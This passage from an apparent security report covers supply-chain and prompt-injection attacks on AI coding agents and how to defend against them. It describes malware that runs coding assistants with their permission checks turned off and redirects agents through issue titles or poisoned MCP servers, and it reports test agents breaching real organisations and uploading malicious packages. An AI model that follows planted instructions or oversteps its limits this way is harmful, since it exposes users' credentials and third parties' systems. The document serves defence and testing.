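The malware ran from an install script. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that it checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and gave any it found a prompt to search the machine. Orca Security found that it started these tools with options that switch off their permission checks. The targets included GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment files and cryptocurrency wallets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* explains that the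 script then put the stolen data in a public repository it created in the victim's own GitHub account, so the attacker needed no server.

The eight malicious versions were available for 5 hours and 20 minutes. StepSecurity estimated that thousands of developers may have been exposed, and called the attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. From 28 August, attackers used the stolen credentials to make victims' private repositories public and copy them into other compromised accounts, so the code stayed available even if the owner made the original private again. They relied mostly on long-lived login tokens from GitHub's command-line tool.

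The script already ran with the developer's rights, so the assistants gave it no new access and were not confused deputies in the strict sense. They probably made the search more flexible, because a model can look for anything resembling a password, while an ordinary script needs a list of places to check. Security software is also less likely to flag them, since the developer had installed and trusted them. It is unclear how many more secrets they found, because the script also collected secrets by itself.

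Disabling install scripts would have stopped the malware before it reached the coding assistants. Waiting three days before installing new releases would also have worked, because the malicious ones were available for less time than that. Installing packages in a container without credentials would have left the malware little to steal. Requiring the developer to approve each of the assistant's actions would not have helped, because the malware turned off the approval prompts. A sandbox around the assistant would not have contained the install script, which ran outside it.

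Later malware has used the developer's own sessions instead of starting new ones. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm from February 2026 that added rogue MCP servers to the settings files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. Those servers used prompt injection to steer the assistant into collecting keys. Miasma, a malware toolkit that became public in June, has a module for altering the same files. In these cases the limits on the agent do matter, because the malware depends on the agent to collect the keys.

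### Agents inside pipelines

Some projects run an agent in their pipeline whenever someone opens an issue, to label it or draft a reply. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, so a stranger can decide when the agent runs and what it reads. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that start from an outsider's copy of the code, but a workflow started by an issue belongs to the project and can use the project's secrets.

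In early 2026, Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a GitHub workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and Claude could run commands. In February, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take control of Claude through text in an issue's title. Claude's job had no publishing credential, but it shared a build cache with the job that had one. TanStack's attackers exploited the same weakness three months later.

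Cline removed the workflow and tried to replace its credentials, but one npm token remained valid. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, adding an install script that put the agent program OpenClaw on users' machines. The attacker could have installed something much worse. The release stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline confirmed that the publisher had used a compromised token, and Khan reported that another person had found his test and used it to attack Cline.

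An agent that labels issues only needs to read one issue and choose a label. The project could give it a single tool for adding labels, with no command line and no access to the cache, and keep the release in a workflow that restores nothing from other jobs. A planted instruction could still produce a wrong label.

### The owner's token in LiteLLM's agent platform

LiteLLM's October compromise also involved an agent system, although nobody had to trick an agent. The key that the company exposed in May and never revoked belonged to the LiteLLM Agent Platform. Dholakia and Jaffer's *May Townhall Updates* had presented the platform as their biggest bet yet.

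The platform used a GitHub token to file pull requests. The Vanguard USA reports that the token was the command-line login of the organisation's owner, not that of a service account (an identity created for one program), and that nobody had limited its scope, which covered every repository.

With a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories, the attacker could not have switched off the release repository's restrictions.

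A shorter lifetime alone would have helped much less. The attacker was inside the platform that used the token, so if the platform had renewed it every hour, the attacker could have taken each new one. A short lifetime helps when someone copies a token and uses it later, but only a narrow scope limits the damage when the attacker controls the program that receives the tokens.

### Credentials for a single task

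GitHub can issue tokens that cover one repository and one kind of access. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes using them on ordinary build machines, which Buildkite calls agents. Each token can only read the contents of one repository and expires after an hour. A coding agent that has to submit its work needs slightly more access, such as permission to push to a branch that nobody releases from.

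A team can also keep the token away from the agent. Tuskira's AI Agent Gateway is an open-source program that sits between agents and their tools. The agent sends it a key and the name of a profile. If that profile may use the requested tool, the gateway attaches the real credential to the outgoing call. It checks each call as it happens, so it refuses calls to tools the agent was never offered, even if a planted instruction names one.

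Help Net Security points out two defaults that weaken this arrangement. A gateway key that isn't tied to a profile lets its holder request any profile, so a leaked key is far more useful to an attacker than it should be. The demonstration setup stores the text of model requests and responses, which may contain code and prompts. The gateway also holds everyone's credentials in one place, which makes it a target for the same reason as LiteLLM.

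Neither measure detects when the agent takes a permitted action on the wrong person's instructions. If the profile allows the agent to comment on issues, the gateway will attach the credential to a comment even if the agent wrote it by following instructions a customer planted.

### Sandboxes and allow-lists

A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can do, whichever commands the model issues. It typically confines writing to the project's folder, hides places such as the SSH key directory, and filters network traffic. It needs both file and network limits, because an agent with unrestricted file access can alter a file that later runs outside the sandbox, and open network access would let it send out everything it can read.

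The filter usually works from an allow-list of addresses the agent may contact. The engineers might list GitHub, a documentation site and their internal registry, which would supply only packages they have approved. That rules out both package names that models invent and bait packages written to attract agents.

Malware can still send stolen data out through an allowed address. The Nx malware sent everything it stole to GitHub, which almost every developer's list would include. Engineers therefore have to restrict which sites the agent can reach and use the token's scope to limit what it can write on GitHub. On cloud servers, they also need to block the metadata address, a local address from which a program can request the machine's credentials. Tuskira's gateway always blocks it.

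Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, because commands that stay inside the limits don't need a person's approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code cut its permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks a sandbox stops.

These limits also matter when nobody has planted an instruction. In 2026, agents under test acted on public registries and real systems in ways their testers had not intended. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious package one model had uploaded to PyPI had run on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. Both incidents affected outside parties, so a laboratory that tests such agents should check from outside the test environment that they cannot reach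 a public registry.

### Policies written as rules

A sandbox treats all of an agent's commands alike, but a team may want to allow an action in one form and forbid it in another. *Progent* (2025), a research project on controlling agents' privileges, provides a small language for such rules. A program checks the name and arguments of each tool call against them before the call runs. For the bug fix, the engineers might write these rules:

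- allow the agent to read and edit files in the project's source folder;
- allow it to push, but only to branches whose names begin with `fix/`;
- refuse every other call.

The check happens outside the model, so the wording of a bug report can't override it. The rules can also change during the task, for example by removing the agent's right to push once it has opened its pull request. *Progent* reports that this reduced the attack success rate to zero in several standard tests while the agents remained about as useful as before.

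That result is harder to achieve with coding agents. In AgentDojo, one of the main tests, agents handle email, banking and travel through narrow tools, such as one that sends a payment. A coding agent's main tool is a command line, which can do almost anything. If the rules permit the command that runs the project's tests, the agent can execute whatever code it likes by writing it into a test file, which it must be able to edit, and then running the tests. Rules about commands therefore need a sandbox, while rules about narrow tools, such as those of the issue-tracker server, can work without one.

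### How often people approve

Most coding agents can ask the user before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of these requests.

Most permission requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But a dangerous request then looks much like the many approved before it. An engineer who gets 60 requests a day would approve about 56 at that rate. If a sandbox removed 84 percent of the requests, she would see about ten and could reasonably read each one. The approval rate and the 84 percent figure come from different measurements, so this is only a rough illustration of why fewer requests may give better protection.

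Anthropic's other answer is auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks those that look unsafe or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, 2026).

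A check that catches most overstepping is clearly an improvement for an engineer who approves every permission request or has turned the requests off, but it may be worse for one who reads each request. The 17 percent figure is also uncertain, because 52 cases are few and because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it passes.

Human approval is most useful for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release, changing the main branch or adding a dependency. Engineers can have GitHub, rather than the agent, require these approvals, so that they stay in place if malware turns off the agent's permission prompts, as the Nx malware did. This works only if the login on the laptop can't change GitHub's rules, so an engineer who administers the organisation should do that from a separate account that her agent never uses.

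## Testing components, pipelines and agents

Sandboxes and approval rules limit the damage a bad component can do once a team is using it. The team can also examine most components before giving them access to any credentials.

### Reading and running a package

Static analysis examines a package's files without running them. An engineer or a program unpacks the archive and looks for encoded text, install scripts, code that opens network connections and files that run when Python starts. Comparing the package with its public source also helps, and would have revealed the extra files in LiteLLM's October release.

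The engineers can also install and import the package on an isolated machine and record what it does there. On Linux, `strace` logs the requests a program makes to the operating system, including the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. If the machine holds fake credentials, reading them without a good reason is a sign that the program is malicious.

*Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers test their own MCP server, which helps agents search code. For every change, they run the server under `strace` and fail the build if it contacts anything except the local machine, DNS and GitHub's release service. They use a trial installation to check that the installer doesn't write to the directories that hold SSH or cloud keys. They also check that 23 malformed or hostile requests don't crash the server. Before a release, they scan the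 finished program with more than 70 antivirus engines. Users have to trust that the publisher runs these tests honestly, but they can repeat the network and installation checks themselves.

A sandbox records only what a package does during the test. The `mailreader` package did nothing harmful unless the same process had loaded `requests`, and LiteLLM's October release checked an outside file that was still empty that day.

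Static checks produce false alarms, especially when the danger depends on context. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, reviewers confirmed 95.0 percent of the alerts about install instructions that download a script and run it immediately. They confirmed only 44.2 percent of the alerts about flawed dependencies, even though loading the flawed package was enough for a skill's alert to be confirmed. As the earlier counts show, nearly all the alerts about printed credentials were false.

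### How many alarms are real

If malicious packages are rare, even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers:

real share = (s × d) ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Here *s* is the share of packages that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious packages the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless packages it flags.

The table uses 750 new projects a day, the middle of the range PyPI reports. The other inputs are assumptions. The scanner catches 90 percent of malicious projects and flags 5 percent of harmless ones, or 0.5 percent in the last column.

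| Assumed malicious share | Malicious projects a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Same, if the scanner flags 0.5% of harmless projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.5% | 26.5% |
| 2% | 15 | 13.5 | 36.8 | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 75 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 66.7% | 95.2% |

If 2 percent of projects were malicious, reviewers would get about 50 alarms a day, a full day's work for one person at ten minutes each. Catching every malicious project rather than 90 percent of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 26.9 to 29.0 percent. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten instead would raise it to 78.6 percent.

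Attackers also poison packages that people already use, as they did with LiteLLM. If a registry received 20,000 updates a day and one was malicious, the same scanner would raise about 1,000 false alarms that day. However, a scanner can compare each update with the previous version. An install script added to a package that never had one is much more suspicious than the same script in a new project.

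### Scanners for skills and MCP servers

*MalSkillBench* tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The malicious set contains the 703 skills from ClawHub described earlier, 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites and 3,214 skills that a language model wrote for the benchmark. To confirm that the generated skills worked, the researchers ran each in a container with a coding agent, recorded its system activity and had another model judge the results. They discarded the 14.4 percent of candidates that failed this check.

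The table below shows the results for five scanners. The last two columns apply each scanner's error rates to 500 new skills a day, roughly the number *MalSkillBench* gives for major platforms, assuming 1 percent are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms a day, real / false | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4.9 / 116 | 4% |
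| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 4.6 / 181 | 2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 4.3 / 77 | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 1.4 / 10 | 12% |
| VirusTotal, many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | 1.1 / 0.5 | 69% |

In the benchmark, where half of the skills were malicious, 80.5 percent of Sentry's alarms were real. If 1 percent of skills were malicious, only 4 percent of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. The false-alarm rates may differ for ordinary submissions, because the benchmark's harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

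A small team can tolerate Sentry's false alarms, though a registry might prefer a scanner with fewer. The four engineers install a skill perhaps once a month, and a false alarm means one careful reading of a file they should read anyway.

Scanners that depend on known signs of malware do badly when the attack is in a skill's instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 percent of the skills with malicious code but 74.8 percent of those that relied on prompt injection. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 percent of the prompt-injection skills, so the detailed results in *MalSkillBench* don't support its summary's claim that the strongest scanner collapses on prompt injection.

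The choice of test set can also reverse the ranking. VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent of the whole malicious set but 87.9 percent of the 703 real skills, because most of those delivered ordinary malware. It caught 9.1 percent of the real skills that stole credentials. VirusTotal might therefore suit a team worried about the attacks of early 2026, but probably not one worried about future kinds of attack.

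Package scanners did not reliably separate malicious agent skills from harmless ones. GuardDog caught 15.4 percent of the malicious skills, and OSSGadget caught 97.3 percent but also flagged nearly nine in ten harmless ones. Pairing package scanners with prompt-injection detectors didn't help, because the combinations either flagged most harmless skills or missed most malicious ones.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 13 public sources into 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. It found the same trade-off in the three ready-made scanners it tested, which raised fewer false alarms only by missing far more malicious skills.

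Neither benchmark includes an attacker who keeps editing a skill until a particular scanner passes it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compares only scanners whose source code and detection rules are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison, but an attacker can also use the scanners to test a skill privately before publishing it.

There is less evidence about scanners for MCP servers. *MCPSecBench* (2025) names mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard as tools that check a server before it runs, and distinguishes them from protections that monitor it during use. AI-Infra-Guard's error rates on skills may not carry over to servers. Kraishan's census of the official registry gives reason for caution, since most of its command-injection alarms were false.

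### Checking the pipeline's configuration

A GitHub workflow is a text file, so a program can check it without running it. PyPI recommends zizmor, a tool that finds insecure workflow settings and helps fix them. Faults worth checking for include triggers that run outsiders' code with access to the project's secrets, commands that contain text an outsider wrote, and actions called by a movable tag.

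These checks can't find a stolen token or a weak rule stored outside the workflow files. In the Red Hat attack, npm accepted releases from any branch, and a scan of the workflows on the main branch would have shown nothing wrong. The engineers also need to check the settings on GitHub and the registry by hand.

Carta (2026) claims in *TanStack Compromised* that a commercial tool called Depi found TanStack's weakness on 16 April 2026, 25 days before attackers used it, and alerted customers at once. Depi's vendor published this claim on the day of the attack. The claim is plausible because TanStack's public workflow files showed both the risky trigger and the build cache shared with the release workflow.

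But the post includes no copy of the alert or other independent evidence that the tool made the connection in April. Several things could settle the question:

- A customer could publish the original alert, with the mail server's date on it.
- The repository's history could show whether the workflow files already had both faults on 16 April.
- The vendor could list every other project that Depi flagged that month, so that outsiders could estimate its false-alarm rate.

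Even if the date is right, the length of the list matters, because a warning about TanStack would have been valuable as one of 20 alerts but easy to overlook as one of 20,000. The post also doesn't mention any warning to TanStack's maintainers, who could have fixed the workflow.

### Attacking the agent on purpose

To test an agent, researchers plant instructions in the material it reads and record whether it follows them. *MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,348 cases that tests agents against poisoned tool descriptions, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Wang, Gao and colleagues added one poisoned tool to each server's genuine list, gave the agent a harmless request, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

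Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8 percent, and no model refused more than 3 percent of the attacks. The most effective attacks changed only a detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current agents.

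Wang and colleagues also took attack texts from an older test, which hides instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. These texts almost never worked against two versions of a small Qwen model. An agent that passes a test with planted bug reports may therefore still be vulnerable to a hostile MCP server.

AgentDojo (2024), one of the tests that Progent's researchers used, hides an attacker's instructions in tool results. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task in one version of AgentDojo. The test measures how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's task. Both tasks can succeed in the same run, so a user may get a correct answer and not notice the attack.

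AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence can learn to recognise them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the attacks repeatedly, based only on which attempts had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones through. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones. Vague requests were also riskier, because an agent told to do whatever a message asks is much easier to redirect than one given a specific task.

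Fixed attacks also tend to ask for something obviously unrelated to the user's request. For *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote attacks that keep most of the correct answer and change one part. In a code-completion task, for example, the planted instruction asks the model to turn off a certificate check by default. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on ten sets of document tasks and two agent tests, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn.

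With three attempts per task, every model was more vulnerable to the new attacks than to the fixed ones, on both agent and document tasks. On document tasks, success rates rose by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for error-causing attacks and by 1.7 to 17.3 points for harmful ones. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate of error-causing attacks rose from 3.2 to 36.7 percent. Gong and colleagues gave their attack generator a correct answer to each task, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have, but they didn't adapt the attacks to each model, as a determined attacker would.

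The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that human attackers in a public competition succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 percent of their chats. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the same model in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100.

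If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that attempts almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. A useful test therefore needs many scenarios, with repeated attempts at each.

Results also depend on the tasks. In scenarios that appear to involve legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that hidden instructions succeeded 58.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software. The rate for the same Claude model in OpenClaw was 12.5 percent. The engineers cannot tell from published rates how their own agent will behave with their tools and issue tracker.

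### Why a result expires

A scan covers one set of files and, as rug pulls show, provides almost no evidence about the next version. Badhe and Tiwari point out that agents may start using an updated skill without anyone reviewing it, while the skill keeps the trust its earlier version earned. Engineers should therefore record each result with the hash of the files they tested, and treat files with a new hash as untested.

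Engineers cannot record a hash in advance for text that an agent fetches at run time. A skill that tells the agent to read a web page can pass every scan and then become harmful when the page's owner edits the page. For such text, engineers can only test how the agent handles hostile instructions in general.

Engineers' own changes can also make a test result obsolete. For the smallest Qwen model in *MCPTox*, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. Engineers therefore have good reason to repeat the agent tests when they switch models, change a setting or update the agent program.

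### A test plan for the team

The engineers can run the following tests with free tools and fake credentials. They should run them on machines that hold no real secrets and can't reach production systems or public registries.

| What to test | How | When | Result that blocks use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and other direct dependencies | Compare the package with its source and previous version; install and import it while logging files and connections | Whenever the lock file changes | An unexplained extra file, a connection to an unexpected address, or a read of a fake key |
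| Transitive dependencies | Run a package scanner on the versions that changed | Whenever the lock file changes | Any alarm, until an engineer has explained it |
| Release pipeline | Run zizmor; check GitHub and registry settings by hand | Every workflow change; settings monthly | Outsiders' code running with secrets, a release job that restores a shared cache, or an action without a commit hash |
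| MCP server | Read every tool description; run the server with a fake token and send it malformed requests | Every new version or changed description | A description that gives orders about other tools or files, or an unexpected connection |
| Skill | Read every file; run a scanner that misses little; try it in a container | Every change | An instruction to install unknown software or open files the task doesn't need |
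| Sandbox | Run a harmless script that tries to read a fake key, contact an unlisted address and push to the main branch of a test repository | Weekly, and after any change to the agent's settings | Any attempt that succeeds |
| Agent | Plant instructions in test bug reports and tool descriptions, some obvious and some that alter one detail of a correct fix | Every new model or agent version, and quarterly | A fake secret leaving the machine, or an action or code change the engineer didn't request |

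The sandbox test is the most informative for the effort. Its script tries the forbidden actions directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether a planted sentence gets the model to try them. If an attempt succeeds, the engineers can fix the setting that allowed it and run the script again.

A clean result from the agent test is weaker evidence. If 30 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 attacks, all of them failures, and the limit would apply only to attacks like the ones the engineers tried. Engineers should treat a successful attack as a reason to remove a permission, but they shouldn't give the agent a publishing credential because every attack failed.

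## Detecting a compromise and revoking credentials

Some malicious releases will pass every test a team runs. The damage then depends on how soon somebody notices and the victims revoke the credentials the release stole.

### Detection, removal and revocation

The timeline of a malicious release has three intervals: detection, from publication to the first report; removal, from that report until the registry takes the release down; and revocation, from removal until the victims revoke the stolen credentials. A registry can shorten detection and removal for everyone at once, but revocation is up to each victim because a registry such as PyPI cannot cancel a victim's cloud keys.

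| Release on PyPI | Detection | Removal | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | Some keys from the campaign still worked in August |
| Telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, October | About 6 min | About 95 min | Varies; the thief began testing keys after about 4.5 hours |

The March figures come from PyPI, which quarantined both packages. Quarantine stops installers from finding a project but keeps its files, so an administrator can restore it after a false alarm. The Telnyx quarantine was automatic. Reports from PyPI's pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. Without that weighting, anyone could take a popular package offline by filing a few false reports.

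The quarantine of Telnyx was automatic, but it took 45 minutes longer than that of LiteLLM. PyPI doesn't explain why, but it measures the removal interval from the first report by anyone, so the interval may include a long wait for a trusted reporter.

In October, security companies noticed the bad LiteLLM release within minutes, but Jensen and Wang write that the company behind LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI froze the release some 25 minutes later. The container images stayed up for another hour because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A project that publishes software therefore needs at least two people who can withdraw a release, and a contact address that somebody reads at night.

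### Why stolen keys stay valid for months

By August, security companies had obtained copies of the data stolen in the March campaign. According to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechRadar, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said some of the keys still worked almost five months after the theft, even though victims had publicly claimed to have replaced them all. Beaumont gave no number, so the share may be small. Those keys had already gone unrevoked for around 140 days, about 1,300 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI.

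Some victims don't know they have been compromised. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes one set of files in which a programmer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while a server name pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A warning based on the email address could have gone to the wrong security team.

A team should therefore search its own installation records instead of waiting for a warning. Published windows for the March attack range from 40 minutes to more than six hours, the longer figure coming from a Google investigation, according to eSecurity Planet. Searching the longest window takes only a few extra checks.

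Arresting the attackers doesn't make stolen keys safe. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP. But at least two security companies had copies of the stolen data by August, so other people may have copies too.

### How thieves use AI credentials

Help Net Security, citing Wiz, reports that the October thief began testing stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines. The tests checked whether each account could use Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. In a few environments, the thief went on to list the account's users, roles and access keys.

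Martin instead counts the four and a half hours from the upload of the release, which means testing began at about 16:09 UTC, less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the release. On Help Net Security's count, a team whose keys were stolen at 13:00 had until about 17:30. On either count, a team that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

Martin adds that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release. That is weak evidence of safety, because only five days had passed and companies rarely announce such breaches early.

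Running AI models on somebody else's account is called LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises research by Google's threat intelligence group and the security company Mandiant, which handled several cases in 2026. One group typically breaks in, and another resells the access. A service called Jet Night offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls on a victim's keys in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars, or about $2,000 a minute.

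This ready market may explain why, as Jensen and Wang report, the person who broke into LiteLLM's systems in October looked mainly for keys to AI providers. A hard spending limit on each key caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft. The four engineers could set the limit for their assistant at a few times its normal daily cost.

### Signals a team can monitor

No single signal would have revealed all the incidents of 2025 and 2026, and each has a blind spot.

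| Signal | What it could have revealed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A runner connects to an unfamiliar address | Malware sending out stolen data | Data sent through an allowed site, such as GitHub |
| A release has no matching source | LiteLLM's malicious versions in March | The October release, which had a clean source tag |
| A workflow runs unexpectedly | The theft of secrets from LiteLLM's repositories in October | A malicious run that looks like an ordinary release |
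| Someone uses a decoy credential | The testing of stolen AWS keys in October | A thief who never tries the decoy |
| An agent runs unusual commands | The Nx malware's use of coding assistants | Harmful code inside an ordinary test run |
| Spending on AI models jumps | Large-scale resale | Small test requests |

Outbound connections are easier to monitor on a runner than on a laptop, because a runner does the same few jobs every day. Security Arsenal, a security company, suggests an alert whenever Python or pip contacts anything outside a list of known package sources. It warns that build servers and machines for AI work need their own exceptions. Without these, a legitimate model download would trigger the alert. The alert usually arrives after the data has left, so it speeds up detection but doesn't prevent the theft, whereas blocking unlisted addresses does both.

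A publisher can check every few minutes whether the registry lists a version that the project didn't release. This check would have exposed LiteLLM's two malicious versions in March within minutes, but it would have missed the October release, which had a matching version on GitHub. Messaging every engineer whenever a release goes out would have helped more, since somebody might have noticed an unplanned release.

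The October attacker held the owner's token for 11 days before the release. The workflows that copied out secrets left traces, as did the change to the release repository's restrictions. A team can set alerts for a changed workflow file on an unreviewed branch, a job that uses a secret for the first time, and any change to the rules protecting a repository.

A decoy credential looks like a real key but gives access to nothing, and no program uses it, so any attempt to use it probably means it was stolen. Decoys can catch thieves whom spending alerts miss. One group in the Google research tested its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger those alerts. A decoy AWS key on a runner would probably have raised an alarm when the October thief started testing, but the thief was testing the real keys by then too, so an engineer would have had to respond at once.

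Wiz uses a related method, running decoy systems to see what attackers do. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM and tried to extract credentials from running AI systems.

A useful log for coding agents lists each session's commands, when they ran, who started the session and what the agent had read. In such a log, the Nx malware would have stood out as a session that no engineer started, with permission checks turned off. No study discussed here measures how often these logs reveal an attack. They can also miss one, because an agent that runs the project's tests leaves the same entry whether or not someone has put harmful code in a test file.

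Some spending alerts will have innocent causes. In July, a fault in LiteLLM's gateway prevented some cached prompts from being reused, and LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same work. An alert set at twice the normal cost would rightly have gone off, but engineers would have been looking for stolen credentials rather than a bug.

### Logs that hold secrets, and logs that disappear

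Monitoring creates copies of sensitive data. In March, LiteLLM found that some guardrails were recording users' keys. Administrators could read the keys in the gateway's spending logs, and anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could read them in its traces, the detailed records of each request. LiteLLM doesn't know how long this had been happening.

A similar bug affected code that connects LiteLLM to Braintrust, a service for monitoring AI applications. Braintrust's *litellm instrumentation may record provider credentials* explains that the code could store provider keys in traces, and that upgrading stops new leaks but leaves the recorded keys in place. Affected users also have to replace those keys, because deleting the old traces doesn't help if someone has already read or copied them.

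The safest design removes secrets before writing a log. If investigators need to know which key someone used, the log can include the key's name or a short fingerprint. The guardrail flaw shows that this filtering can fail, so engineers should also send a decoy key through the gateway and search their logs for it.

Investigators can't rely on logs that an intruder can erase. IT-Administrator reports that in October the attacker used a third stolen account to delete the workflow records of the test and production stages. LiteLLM could still reconstruct the attack from other evidence, but a smaller team might not have had any.

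Teams can preserve evidence of a compromise by continuously copying logs to storage that GitHub accounts cannot alter. The copying program needs permission to add records but not to change or delete them, and nobody should keep the storage administrator's login on an everyday laptop. An alert for deleted workflow records is also useful, since engineers rarely have a reason to delete them.

LiteLLM's *security best practices* advises operators to switch on audit logs, which record when someone creates or deletes a key or changes a user's role. These logs help operators find accounts that an intruder has added. In one of the Google cases, the intruder disguised an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

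### Stopping the machine first

Responders advise isolating an infected machine before revoking the tokens on it, because some malware reacts to revocation. In November 2025, researchers at GitLab found that a version of the Shai-Hulud worm would destroy the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. Revoking a victim's tokens while the worm was running could have triggered this.

Disconnecting the network may not be enough, because a program that tests for access may react to a failed connection as it would to a refused token. Pausing a virtual machine or cutting a laptop's power stops the malware itself. Cutting the power also erases the contents of memory, which investigators might have wanted, but saving the files is usually more important.

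Restarting an infected machine can also trigger malicious code. The October LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started. The Nx malware added a shutdown command to the files a terminal reads when it opens, so each new terminal session shut the computer down, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Engineers can avoid both problems by examining a copy of the disk on a clean machine, without starting the infected system.

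LiteLLM's October advice, as IT-Administrator relays it, was to use the command line to delete the malicious files, stop the background process, preferably rebuild the environment, and only then change the keys. That order keeps new keys off an infected machine, but the thief can use the old keys until the rebuild is done. Engineers can instead revoke the old keys from another computer as soon as the infected one is off, and issue new ones after the rebuild.

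### Replacing credentials together

Replacing stolen credentials is called rotation. Teams often do it one credential at a time, which can hand the thief the replacements.

Suppose a thief has the engineers' GitHub and PyPI tokens, and the engineers keep the PyPI token in their repository's secrets. The engineers replace the PyPI token on Monday and plan to replace the GitHub token on Wednesday. On Tuesday the thief uses the GitHub token to run a workflow that copies out the new PyPI token. The thief can now publish a release, while the engineers believe that PyPI is safe.

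Trivy's slow replacement of its credentials after the February theft may have let attackers back in the same way.

A safer procedure has six steps:

1. **Stop the infected machine** and copy its disk.
2. **List every credential it could reach**, whether or not there is evidence that anyone took it.
3. **Revoke all of them from a clean machine**, starting with those that can read or create others, such as an organisation owner's token or a cloud administrator's key.
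4. **Issue replacements** only to clean or rebuilt machines, with narrower permissions where possible.
5. **Try each old credential** and confirm that the service refuses it.
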